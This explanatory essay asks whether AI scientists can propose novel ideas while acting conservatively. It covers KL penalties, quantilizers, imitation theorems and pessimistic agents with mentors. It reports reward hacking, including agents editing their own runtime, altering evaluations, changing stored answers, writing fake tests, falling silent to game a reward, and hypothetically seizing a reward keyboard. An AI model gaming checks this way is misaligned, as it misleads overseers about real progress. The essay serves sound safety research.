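# Can an AI scientist be conservative in action yet creative in proposals?

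## What an AI scientist does and why caution might cost it discoveries

An AI scientist is an AI system that carries out several steps of research, such as forming hypotheses, planning and running experiments, and analysing the results. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reserves the term for systems that join substantial parts of the research cycle, which excludes programs that only make predictions. An early example was Adam, a robot whose makers reported in 2009 that it had formed hypotheses about what genes do and tested them with its own equipment, within one narrow and highly structured area of biology.

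Recent AI scientists run on large language models, and most of them work in machine learning or data analysis, where an experiment is a computer program. In biomedicine, people still do the bench work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) lists Google's Co-Scientist among the systems whose hypotheses human collaborators then tested in the laboratory. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a community roadmap, similarly reports that the best-funded recent efforts that ran the whole research cycle without people did so only in computational work.

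People who build AI scientists want them to come up with ideas nobody has had before, and to do so without cheating. Some ways of preventing cheating keep a system close to familiar behaviour, which seems likely to limit discovery. How much it does so depends on which parts of research the caution applies to.

### From an idea to a paper

In *The Agentic Scientist*, Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) describe a system of the same name that they developed at the company Sakana AI. It starts from a task specification, which a person can write or the system can draft from a short brief. The specification contains a starting program and an evaluation program that returns a score. The system then works in cycles, each of which runs two agents in turn. An agent here is a language model with tools for reading files, editing code and running commands.

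The ideation agent first reads the task, the record of earlier attempts and a description of the best program so far. It may not run experiments or alter any program. Its output is only text: a title, a falsifiable hypothesis, an ordered plan and a rubric (a list of checks that the finished work must pass). The execution agent then takes the plan into a separate workspace, where it edits the code, runs it, checks the score and tries again until it has used up its evaluation budget. This step changes files, the load on the machines and the weights of any model the program trains.

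When the cycles are over, the system reruns the highest-scoring correct program with single parts removed or altered to find which parts produced the gain. These reruns, called ablations, also execute code. Some of the remaining analysis only requires reading logs, and some requires running the finished model again. The write-up stage produces text. One agent drafts the manuscript, and another checks its numbers against the stored results on a read-only copy of the files.

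One of the campaigns shows how small a part of this work proposing an idea can be. Lange and colleagues gave the system a published method that turns a document into a small add-on to a language model's weights, so that the model can answer questions about the document without having the text in its input. For a long document, the method makes one add-on per chunk and merges them all, which causes facts from different chunks to get confused. Running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the system tried a redesigned architecture, extra training objectives and other ways of merging, but none of these got past 51.7% accuracy. It then proposed using the question to choose which chunk's add-on to apply, and accuracy rose to 90.8%. Two smaller changes brought it to 98.0%. The test was artificial: finding four-digit numbers hidden in long texts. Whether the approach works elsewhere is an open question.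 The proposal fits in a sentence, but testing each such proposal meant editing a program and training a model for up to three hours on a single graphics processor.

Systems of this kind already get results that reviewers take seriously. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a predecessor, The AI Scientist. With the organisers' consent, the researchers submitted three of the system's papers to a lenient conference workshop, which accepted 70% of submissions. One paper scored above the average threshold for acceptance before they withdrew it as agreed. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system improved on the methods of 86 out of 107 papers from leading machine-learning conferences.

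### Reward, policy and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more of it. Training adjusts the agent's policy, which is the rule, possibly random, it uses to choose its next action based on what has happened so far. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for getting a mug into the sink and loses some for breaking it. Over many attempts, the robot's policy comes to favour careful trips to the sink.

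Suppose the designers reward the robot for a room with little visible clutter. It can put everything where it belongs, or push things under the table and into the wrong cabinets. Both earn the reward, and the second may be quicker. The second is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers would reject if they understood it.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, express this as a simple formula for language models that learn from an automatic checker. Let p_G be the probability that the model gives a correct answer, and p_H the probability that it gives a wrong answer that the checker accepts (a hack). They assume that the checker accepts every correct answer, so the expected reward is p_G + p_H. Training raises this sum regardless of how it divides between the two. If p_G falls from 0.30 to 0.25 while p_H rises from 0.10 to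 0.35, the reward rises from 0.40 to 0.60 even though the model answers correctly less often. The problem can also compound because, other things being equal, a larger share of hacks among accepted answers makes the next update push harder towards hacks.

AI scientists do this too. The AI Scientist edited its own code to get more running time. Later, Lange and colleagues asked agents for a better algorithm for training a model on mathematics problems. In two of its three runs, one of the agents also changed how the test worked, for instance by letting the model answer several times and grading the majority answer. This raised the reported accuracy without improving the training. No automatic check caught the change. The researchers found it in a manual audit and conceded that their instructions had never said the test must stay fixed. The agent itself was not being trained in these runs;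 keeping the programs that scored best was enough to produce this behavior.

### The same search finds both

*AI Finds A Way* collects 26 accounts of AI systems surprising the people who built them, based on work by more than 100 researchers. Sixteen of the accounts are new and told first-hand by the scientists involved. Some describe triumphs, such as AlphaGo's Move 37, which broke with the conventions of Go, or a search program's designs for quantum optics experiments that its author had thought impossible. Many of the others describe exploits. Dharna and colleagues hold that the same optimisation process produces both, because it selects solutions only by their score, whether they are brilliant insights or clever loopholes.

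FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, made a discovery on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. A language model wrote and rewrote small programs that ranked the points, and an evaluator built a set from each ranking and checked that it was valid. With some help from mathematicians who noticed symmetries in the programs, the search produced the largest improvement in the lower bound in 20 years. Another team's agent found an exploit in NetHack, a dungeon game, where it was trained to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. It scored a success 40% of the time, an unheard-of rate, without leaving the first level. It hunted for a yellow mold, killed it and ate it, and began to hallucinate, so every monster on the screen kept changing its appearance. Eventually one looked like the Oracle, and the reward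 function counted that as reaching her.

The yellow mold and those cap sets were both new finds that earlier algorithms and mathematicians, respectively, had missed. They differ in how well they could be checked. A computer can verify a cap set completely, but the reward function in NetHack did not account for hallucination.

A collection of surprising stories is a poor guide to how often any of this happens, since nobody submits the uneventful runs. But FunSearch alone is good evidence for the claim about a common source. It improved the cap set bound, and one of its researchers told Dharna and colleagues that the same kind of search also found where the reference answer was stored in memory and changed it to make the task easier.

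### The argument that caution suppresses discovery

If breakthroughs and exploits come out of one process, a measure against exploits may well hit breakthroughs. The worry has three premises:

1. Some protections against reward hacking work by penalising the unfamiliar.
2. Discoveries are unfamiliar.
3. The penalty falls on the same outputs that carry the discoveries.

It follows that these protections suppress discovery.

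The first premise describes common practice. Designers often choose a base policy, a model the agent should stay close to, and reduce the agent's reward more the further its behaviour departs from that model. This is reasonable because a learned reward is reliable only for the sort of output it was trained on, so a very high score for unfamiliar output is suspect. But some reward hacks use familiar methods. Taking a majority vote over several answers is a standard technique in machine learning, so a penalty on unfamiliar behaviour might not have prevented it.

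The second premise is nearly true by definition, but "unfamiliar" can mean two things. A discovery is new to the scientific literature, while the penalty depends on how improbable an output is under the base policy. Within a budget of forty attempts, Claude Opus 5 arrived at the idea of choosing add-ons according to the question. It had feedback on earlier attempts but no further training, so the idea cannot have been wildly improbable for that model, and a penalty for straying from the model's policy would have done little to discourage it. The argument applies to discoveries that the base policy would almost never produce.

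For those, the third premise has mathematics behind it. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, study the penalty in image generation and start from a known result about the best policy under it. That policy produces an output x with probability proportional to

π(x) · exp(R(x)/β),

where π(x) is the probability of x under the base policy, R(x) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Two outputs with equal reward therefore keep exactly the ratio they started with. If the base policy makes one of them a thousand times rarer, it stays a thousand times rarer, and to draw level it needs a reward higher by β times the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9β. Why the output is rare makes no difference. An absurd image and an inspired one pay the same price.

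*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports that a heavier penalty for departing from the base policy suppressed reward hacking in a language model, but largely by preventing useful learning. Accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained base model's. Moya and colleagues prove a more general limit. Suppose the checker accepts the same answers in two worlds, but the answers that are correct in one world are hacks in the other, and vice versa. The training record is identical in both worlds, so any correction based only on that record is identical too, and whatever reduces hacks in the first world reduces correct answers in the second. No such correction, including this penalty, can guarantee fewer hacks without a loss of correct answers, though in a particular case the penalty may fall mostly on hacks.

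There is also evidence that the loss can be avoided. In experiments by He and colleagues, applying the penalty only to the roughly 10% of images whose reward looked least trustworthy was enough to prevent hacking. They judged trustworthiness by comparison with two other reward models. Moya and colleagues overcome the limit they identified by adding audits, which reveal whether some of the accepted answers are correct. Both methods add information that the original reward lacks. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* instead changes where the penalty applies. The model trains under one opening instruction, but the penalty covers only its answers under the default one. This reduced hacking and preserved the gains in accuracy. A system that relies heavily on human examples can still find surprising strategies. Diplodocus, a program that learned the board game Diplomacy with substantial guidance from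 human play, came to play Germany as a naval power, which experienced players avoid, and did very well.

So premise 3 is true of a penalty that depends only on unfamiliarity and applies to everything the system produces. None of these experiments measured scientific discovery, and how much a given penalty would reduce an AI scientist's discoveries still has to be measured.

### Proposing freely, acting cautiously

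The proposed solution accepts the first two premises but rejects the third for research, because research can be separated into proposal and execution. A proposal is a hypothesis, design or plan that has been put forward for assessment but not yet carried out. Execution is carrying it out, in code, in a laboratory or elsewhere in the world. The system may propose anything, but a person, a rule or another model decides whether each proposal may be executed. If discoveries come from the proposals and only execution is dangerous, penalizing unfamiliar execution does not prevent discoveries.

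The Agentic Scientist already roughly follows this arrangement, with a read-only ideation agent and a separate execution agent. It separates them for a different reason, which is to keep a clear record of what each experiment was meant to test. The check between the two agents rejects a plan with missing fields or mismatched labels, but it doesn't assess whether the plan is strange or dangerous.

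The escape could fail in two ways. First, if the model that writes the proposals was trained with a penalty on the unfamiliar, its proposals may already be conventional before any gate checks them. Second, a proposal becomes a discovery only when someone tests it, and the test may require unfamiliar actions. Choosing add-ons by question was a new idea, but testing it took only routine steps, an edit to a program and a few hours of computing. An idea that needs a kind of experiment nobody has run before would meet the caution at the execution step.

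## Staying close to a trusted policy

The most common way to make an AI system conservative is to keep its behaviour close to a trusted policy. This is behaviour, usually human, that designers are willing to rely on to avoid particular bad outcomes. Designers can rarely consult the trusted people at every step, so they train a model to imitate them and use that model as the base policy. They then measure how conservative an agent is by how close its policy is to the base policy.

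The usual measure of that distance is the KL divergence. Write π(x) for the probability that the base policy produces an output x, and p(x) for the probability that the trained agent produces it. Then

KL(p‖π) = Σ p(x) · ln(p(x)/π(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, give an intuitive reading. Imagine an observer who watches the outputs without knowing which of the two policies is producing them. If it is the agent, the KL divergence is the amount of evidence for this that the observer can expect to collect. One nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

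The measure suits safety because it is larger when the agent favours actions that the base policy rarely takes. If the agent always takes an action that the base policy takes half the time, the divergence is 0.7 nats. If the base policy takes that action once in a million times, the divergence is 13.8 nats. If the base policy never takes it, the divergence is infinite, so any finite limit rules out every action that the base policy never takes. Total variation distance, which uses differences in probability instead of ratios, lacks this property. Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent maximising reward under a limit on total variation distance raises the probability only of reward-optimal actions, even when the base policy copies the trusted people perfectly. If the reward is flawed, those may be the actions that the designers fear.

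### A price or a cap

Designers can build the distance into training as a price. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard form for language models. Training looks for the policy p that maximises

E[R(x)] − β · KL(p‖π).

The first term is the average reward over the agent's outputs. R typically comes from a model of human preferences, whose errors the agent could exploit. The second term is the penalty, and β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence from the base policy. When β is zero, the agent only maximises R, and when β is very large, it imitates the base policy. The solution is the policy that He and colleagues started from, which multiplies each output's base probability by exp(R(x)/β).

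A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so implementations apply the penalty to each token. The penalty is β times the difference between the agent's and the base policy's log-probabilities for that token. The reward usually comes once, at the end.

The alternative to a penalty for departing from the base policy is a cap, or KL budget. A large enough reward can outweigh any penalty, whereas no reward can justify exceeding the budget. However, the agent may use the whole budget on a single action.

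Developers disagree about whether to keep the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system for models that reason at length, drops it on the grounds that such models move far from their starting point anyway. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models, among others, have also left it out. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) argues for keeping it, partly because it helps to keep a model's outputs varied. In its experiments, however, the penalty came to dominate training and learning slowed, so the researchers replaced the base policy from time to time with a recent copy of the model. After each reset, the penalty measures distance from that copy, so it no longer limits how far the model drifts, over many resets, from the behaviour people first trusted.

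### Quantilizers

A KL limit constrains an average, so an agent can offset a large departure in one place with small ones elsewhere. The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), constrains every action separately. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that it ranks the base policy's actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, weighting each action by its probability under the base policy. To approximate a quantilizer with q = 0.01, an agent can draw a thousand plans from the base policy, rank them and choose one of the best ten at random.

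*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) explains why this is safe. Quantilization divides the base probability of each action in the top fraction by q and gives every other action probability zero, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy. Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the harm from action a that the utility function leaves out. Expected harm is the sum of each action's probability times c(a), so it is at most 1/q times the base policy's expected harm, or ten times for q = 0.1 and a hundred times for q = 0.01. The method is attractive because its designers do not need to know what c is. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves more expected utility.

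MIRI illustrates this with a system whose task is to reduce cancer. The system could do so by making another fatal illness more common, so that fewer people live long enough to develop cancer. A maximiser might choose that plan if its utility function counted only cancer, but a quantilizer would be unlikely to, because people would almost never propose it.

The guarantee is useful only if the base policy's expected harm is already tiny, because a hundred times a moderate harm is unacceptable. Carey shows that it also depends on the utility function leaving out mainly harms. If the function leaves out large benefits too, the quantilizer may discard the beneficial actions and keep seriously harmful ones, even though the base policy is good on average. Repeated use also weakens the guarantee, since a system that quantilizes each of five successive decisions with q = 0.1 can make a particular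 sequence of actions 100,000 times as likely as it was under the base policy.

Quantilizers have worked moderately well in practice. Carey trained agents on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward. Agents that maximised the flawed reward exploited it in all three tasks, and quantilizers did better on the true objective. The most selective quantilizer also did clearly better than plain imitation of human players with the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks.

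### What Move 37 would cost

Move 37 shows how these limits affect a discovery. AlphaGo played it in March 2016, in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. The move was a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge of the board, though players learn to make shoulder hits on the third or fourth. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver, who was with the DeepMind team in Seoul, recalled that players thought the operator had made a mistake.

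Google DeepMind's project page, *AlphaGo*, gives the move a "1 in 10,000 chance of being used" but doesn't specify by whom. In Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten five months earlier, explains that the figure comes from AlphaGo's calculations and is the chance of a player selecting that move. It is therefore a model's estimate of human behaviour, which is what a base policy provides.

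Suppose an agent plays Move 37 with probability s and otherwise follows the base policy. Its KL divergence for that turn is

s · ln(s/0.0001) + (1 − s) · ln((1 − s)/0.9999).

When s is 1, the second term is zero and the KL divergence is ln(10,000), or about 9.2 nats. A quantilizer can play the move with probability at most 0.0001/q, however good the move is.

| How often the agent plays Move 37 | KL divergence | Largest q that permits it | Limit on expected harm, relative to the base policy |
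|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 9.2 nats | 0.0001 | 10,000 times |
| Half the time | 3.9 nats | 0.0002 | 5,000 times |
| 1% of the time | 0.04 nats | 0.01 | 100 times |

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 diverges from its base policy by at most ln(100), or 4.6 nats. An agent free to use a budget of 4.6 nats as it likes could play Move 37 about 57% of the time, while the quantilizer could play it at most 1% of the time. Limiting each action therefore protects better against rare disasters, but it suppresses rare brilliant moves to the same extent.

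Under a KL penalty, how often the policy plays Move 37 depends on the penalty's weight, β. Suppose, for illustration, that the reward is the probability of winning and that Move 37 raises it by ten percentage points over every alternative. The penalised policy plays the move half the time only if β is about 0.011. If β is 0.1, it plays the move in about one game in 3,700.

If a budget of 10 nats must cover a whole game, playing Move 37 with certainty leaves less than one nat for all the other moves. A system could make one such move per game, but it could not adopt a style of play that depends on them.

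People sometimes act in ways that have a low probability under the base policy. In the fourth game, Lee Sedol played Move 78, which helped him win, and Google DeepMind gives it the same 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. A base policy trained on many players describes typical play, so a penalty for departing from it is as large for the best players' best ideas as for a machine's.

### When the base policy is only an imitation

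So far we have assumed that the base policy matches the trusted people exactly. Cohen and colleagues asked what happens when it is only a prediction of them, as it is for a language model trained on human text. An agent that stays close to the prediction can then be far from the people. Suppose the trusted people never take a certain action, and the imitator, which can't be sure of this, gives it a probability of one in a thousand. The imitator is still very close to the people in the sense that training can ensure, because someone watching the people would see almost no evidence that they weren't the imitator. But an agent that copies the imitator exactly, and so is at distance zero from it, is at infinite distance from the people because it sometimes takes an action they never take.

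Their main result, Theorem 1, shows that the problem is much worse for an ideal imitator, which considers every computer program that could have generated the people's actions. Each program starts with a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so simpler explanations count for more. The imitator then lowers the weight of programs that predicted those actions badly. This is called Solomonoff induction, a formal model of careful and open-minded reasoning that no real computer can carry out.

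The theorem applies when an unprecedented event occurs, meaning an event of a given kind that has not yet occurred in the agent's history. One of their examples is the first time that the agent's next action would probably send an email to the White House. From that moment, there is a policy that comes as close as one likes to the maximum reward, while its total KL divergence from the imitator, over the rest of the agent's life, stays below a fixed multiple of

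d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ).

K(x) is the length of the shortest program that computes x. K(U) is this length for the reward function, K(E) for recognising the event, and K(vξ) for the target reward multiplied by the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant d covers a small amount of general code. The formula has no term for how safely the trusted people behaved.

The proof runs as follows:

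1. Take any program that explains the people's behaviour so far. Write a second program that acts identically until the event E happens and then pursues maximum reward.
2. The second program is longer only by the instructions for recognising E and for searching for a high-reward policy. If these take Δ bits, its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the first program's.
3. Since E has never happened, the two programs have made identical predictions. No amount of past data can favour one over the other, so the ratio of their weights has not changed.
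4. The same is true of every program in the mixture. When E happens, the imitator therefore gives a share of roughly 2^(−Δ) to the hypothesis that the people will now pursue maximum reward.
5. An agent that begins to act on this hypothesis departs from the imitator once. After that, its own actions confirm the hypothesis, and the imitator comes to expect more of the same.

More data helps surprisingly little. As the record grows, simple events run out, so the simplest unprecedented event still to come takes more code to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions after enormous amounts of training.

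The theorem is more alarming when the budget is larger. A hundred bits of extra program come to about 69 nats, far more than anyone would allow in a short conversation, but a long-running agent that averages 0.01 nats per token reaches that total in under 7,000 tokens. The argument also assumes that near-maximal reward is dangerous, for instance because the agent can secure it only by taking control of the reward, and that the agent is capable enough to find such a strategy. The language models of 2024 were not capable enough, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledged.

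### The silent teacher

An experiment tested part of the argument, with a language model playing a teacher in conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model without chat training, wrote the student's lines and also served as the teacher's base policy. After each student reply, a small classifier rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as its reward. An episode ended at 256 tokens.

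The team first tried a fixed KL penalty but could not find one that worked. Either the agent found a strategy whose reward made the penalty negligible, or the penalty was so large that the agent never learned anything. They then built a hard cap into the model, limiting total KL to either 10 or 20 nats per episode.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. These tended to bring empty replies, which the classifier rated as neutral, worth 0.5. Empty messages are also short, so more of these rewards fitted into an episode. The agent even switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. The first few empty messages used most of the budget. After that, the base model assigned high probability to further empty messages, so continuing to send them used almost none of the budget, much as in the last step of the proof. With 10 nats, the agent did the same, but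 less reliably.

GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred the untrained base model to the 10-nat teacher in 84.7% of comparisons and to the 20-nat teacher in 88.7%. It also preferred the 10-nat teacher to the 20-nat teacher in 82.3%. A budget of 10 nats is enough for an agent to always do something that the base model does about once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent moved further from human teachers than its distance from the base model, which imitates them, suggests.

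Longer conversations did not make empty messages rarer, even though a fixed total budget left fewer nats per token. With a budget of 10 nats, empty messages were about as frequent as in shorter conversations, and with 20 they were more frequent. Designers should therefore watch the total, since a low average per token can hide one decisive change.

The experiment confirms that an agent can use a modest budget to steer an imitator into simple behaviour that its demonstrators would hardly ever show. The theory also requires high-reward strategies to be simple in general, which the experiment does not confirm, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to this reward. The model and its judge are also long out of date.

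Later tests with newer models have mostly varied the weight of the KL penalty, with mixed results. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that, with an ordinary learned reward, a model trained with the penalty performed much better than one trained without it. In contrast, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found no reduction in reward hacking. It trained Llama-3.1-8B to score well with a judge built on Qwen3-14B, using four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. Reward hacking, as assessed by a stronger judge, was similar at all four weights and with no penalty.

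In the coding experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, the penalty stopped the hacking but also prevented most of the useful learning. The model, Qwen3-4B, could pass by writing its own test function that accepted anything. It did so in 42% to 55% of its answers without the penalty, depending on the instruction it was given, and in none with the penalty.

A plausible reason for the difference is how unusual each hack was before training. In the evaluation, the untrained coding model never wrote the fake test, so the penalty for writing it was large. Text that flatters a judge may consist of phrases a language model often produces, in which case the penalty would be very small.

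### Rewards with extreme errors

A KL limit can also fail because of the reward itself. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the reward into true utility and an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of extremely large values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. They proved that if the error is heavy-tailed and the true utility is not, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base policy, but are no more useful than it is.

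Suppose that the trusted policy produces an output whose reward is 1,000 too high once in a million times. Raising that output's probability to 1% adds about 10 to the average reward and moves the agent roughly 0.08 nats from the trusted policy. Now suppose that the reward is a million too high for one output in a trillion. Raising the probability to 1 in 100,000 also adds 10, but moves the agent only 0.00015 nats. The rarer and larger the error, the less the agent has to change to gain the same reward. In the second case, 99,999 of every 100,000 outputs still look normal.

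If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, the result reverses, and the penalised policy can reach arbitrarily high utility. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, and both appeared to be light-tailed. They also searched for the outputs that one model overrated most. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have diverged from the trusted policy by over 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. A reward with an upper limit, such as a pass-or-fail check, avoids the problem altogether. The silent teacher's reward could not exceed 1 either, so its failure had a different cause. The risk is greater for an AI scientist whose score has no ceiling. If the score is the measured speed of a program, for example, a timing error could make the program appear a million times faster.

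### Hacks and discoveries at the same price

These results imply, although the papers do not say so, that a KL budget in research restricts hacks and discoveries alike, just as the penalty on images restricted both absurd and inspired pictures. A budget of ten nats would let a Go program play Move 37 with certainty, but it also let the teacher fall mostly silent.

The reward is supposed to separate good from bad, and the penalty only limits how far the agent can follow it, but this division doesn't help where the reward is wrong. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that the fixed ratio between equally rewarded images also holds for a language model's answers. If a checker accepts both a hack and a correct answer, the base policy alone determines which one the agent will prefer.

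The penalty can also undo progress. Moya and colleagues analyse a related penalty, which keeps the ratio between the probabilities of two accepted answers at its original value. If one answer is correct, the other is a hack, and the model has come to favour the correct one more than it did at the start, this penalty pulls the model back towards the hack.

A KL budget does guarantee a limit on how often the agent hacks, relative to the base policy. If the base policy hacks once in 10,000 times, an agent with a budget of one nat can hack at most about 16% of the time. The same limit applies to any equally rare discovery, so a KL budget favours discovery only if the base policy is more likely to discover than to hack. That may often be true, since people propose good ideas more readily than they forge test results, and many discoveries combine familiar steps. But it depends on the base policy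 and the task, so designers would have to measure it.

### Least constraint where least is known

We can also infer from Theorem 1 that the constraint would be especially weak in research, because it is weakest in novel situations and research seeks those out. For example, "the first time this agent has controlled an electron microscope" describes an unprecedented event in very few words, and a productive laboratory would produce such events constantly.

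AlphaGo's designers had thousands of expert games to learn from, so a model of human play could give Move 37, a shoulder hit on the fifth line, a probability of only about 1 in 10,000 (9.2 nats of surprisal). At an instrument that no demonstrator has ever used, a well-calibrated imitator has to spread its probability over many courses of action, so an agent can adopt any of them with little KL divergence. A KL limit therefore constrains the agent less where human experience is missing. This may leave room for discovery, but it leaves the same room for exploits, in the situations where designers are least likely to have checked the reward.

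The same gap affects a quantilizer that relies on an imitator. Its expected harm is at most 1/q times the imitator's, but in an unfamiliar setting the imitator's expected harm may be much higher than that of the people it learned from.

The theorem describes an ideal reasoner, and the one experiment took place in an ordinary chat, so neither shows how large the effect would be for a current language model in a laboratory. Cohen and colleagues attribute the weakness to the imitator guessing when it is uncertain what the people would do, and propose replacing it with one that asks for help.

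## Avoiding unprecedented events and unapproved plans

An agent that asks for help needs a rule for when to ask. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) had already proposed one for an agent with no base policy to stay close to. This agent judges every plan by the worst result it still finds plausible. It usually can't rule out a very bad result from an untried plan, so it tends to avoid such plans.

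### Planning for the worst plausible case

The agent keeps a list of world-models. Each is a hypothesis about which observations and rewards follow from any course of action, and each has a weight, which is the agent's degree of belief in it. Models that predicted the latest observation well gain weight and the others lose it, in line with Bayes' rule. To choose what to do, the agent goes down the list from the heaviest model and stops as soon as the models it has taken hold more than a fraction β of its total belief. It then follows the policy π that achieves

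max over π of [min over ν of V(π, ν)],

where ν ranges over those top models and V(π, ν) is the reward that π can expect if ν is true, with later rewards counting for less. The designers choose β, and a higher β makes the agent more pessimistic.

Suppose an AI scientist has to make one measurement and can use either of two assays (laboratory tests). It has three world-models, and the value of an assay is its chance of working.

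| World-model | Weight | Familiar assay | New assay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.07 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0 |

The new assay's expected reward, averaged over the models, is 0.817, so an agent that maximised average reward would run it. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.85 would too, because its belief in model A alone is enough to meet that threshold and it ignores the other two models. With β = 0.95, the agent must also consider model B. The new assay's worst-case reward is then only 0.1, so the agent runs the familiar assay.

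Although the rule has no explicit criterion for novelty, it rejects the new assay because the models' predictions about it differ. They differ because nobody has yet collected the data that would settle the matter.

### What the mentor adds

Left alone, the agent with β = 0.95 would run the familiar assay forever. All three models make the same prediction about that assay, so running it never changes their weights. Cohen and Hutter therefore give the agent a mentor, a person or a policy known to be safe, who can choose an action in its place. At each step the agent randomly draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behavior, each according to its weight. It then calculates what the mentor would earn if both models were right. The agent lets the mentor choose if that amount exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

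Suppose the margin is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2, and the agent is sure the mentor would run the new assay. With probability 0.9, the agent draws model A, in which the mentor would earn 0.9 and the agent 0.5. The margin is below the difference of 0.4 with probability 0.2, so the agent defers with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If the mentor runs the new assay and it works, the weight of model A rises to 0.81/0.817, or about 0.99. That weight alone now exceeds β, so the agent can run the new assay by itself.

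If the agent instead expects the mentor to run the familiar assay, it gains nothing by deferring, and the new assay is never tried. A new assay is tried only when the mentor would have introduced it anyway. The agent can ask the mentor to act, but it cannot describe the new assay and ask whether it is worth trying. This is the wrong way round for an AI scientist, since people hope to get ideas from it and supply the judgement themselves.

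### Respecting precedent

Cohen and Hutter prove three results, on the assumption that the true world and the mentor's real policy are among the models the agent considers:

1. In the long run, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's.
2. The probability that the agent defers to the mentor falls to zero.
3. For any event in a broad class, designers can set β high enough that the agent almost certainly never causes that event for the first time. Either the mentor causes it or it never happens.

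The proof of the third result uses the same kind of construction as the proof of Theorem 1 on KL budgets, but here the construction restrains the agent. It uses a doomsday copy of the true world-model, which makes identical predictions until event E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Before E happens, no data can count against the copy. If β is high enough to keep the copy among the top models, any plan that triggers E at once has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then prefers another plan, or defers if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

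The designers don't need to describe E, or even to have thought of it. They do need a great deal of pessimism. The probability that the agent breaks the precedent is at most

(1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the initial weight of the true model and c is the weight of the doomsday copy relative to it. Suppose that a model's weight halves with every extra bit of program and that E takes 20 bits to describe. Then c is about one in a million. Even if the agent starts with half its belief on the truth, guaranteeing a risk below 1% takes a β within about five billionths of 1. A long apprenticeship under the mentor can raise w, as Cohen and Hutter point out, but it leaves c unchanged.

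Pessimism may also discourage reward hacking. Suppose that people type in the agent's reward at a keyboard. Two models fit the record equally well: the reward is whatever the keyboard registers, or it is how satisfied the people are. An agent that maximises average reward could gain by seizing the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that considers both models plausible would judge the seizure by the second, which predicts little reward for it. Cohen and Hutter offer this only as an informal argument.

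The agent can still do better than its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, one of which earns 1 and the other 0.5. However high β is, the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter also expect a 99% pessimistic agent to exploit patterns that people overlook, if the evidence for them is strong enough. That would help an AI scientist reanalyse existing data. But both actions in the coin example were familiar, and the theorem gives no similar reason to expect the agent to outperform its mentor through unfamiliar ones.

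### When a sentence is an event

Whether such an agent could propose freely depends on what counts as an event. Cohen and Hutter define an event as any set of histories that end with an action the agent has just chosen, whether or not that action has physical effects. If the agent acts by writing text, "the agent has just proposed an experiment on bats" describes an event, just as "the agent has just switched on the centrifuge" does. A new proposal is therefore an unprecedented event too.

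However, any action fits many descriptions, some of which have precedents. For example, a sentence that nobody has written before is "a new sentence", and the mentor has probably written thousands of those, but it may also be the first to suggest a certain treatment for a certain disease. Each unprecedented description has its own doomsday copy, which gets more weight when the description is shorter. At a given β, the guarantee therefore covers events with short descriptions and weakens as the descriptions get longer. An agent of this kind could probably write many elaborate variations on known themes, but would tend to avoid being the first to mention a simple, radical idea.

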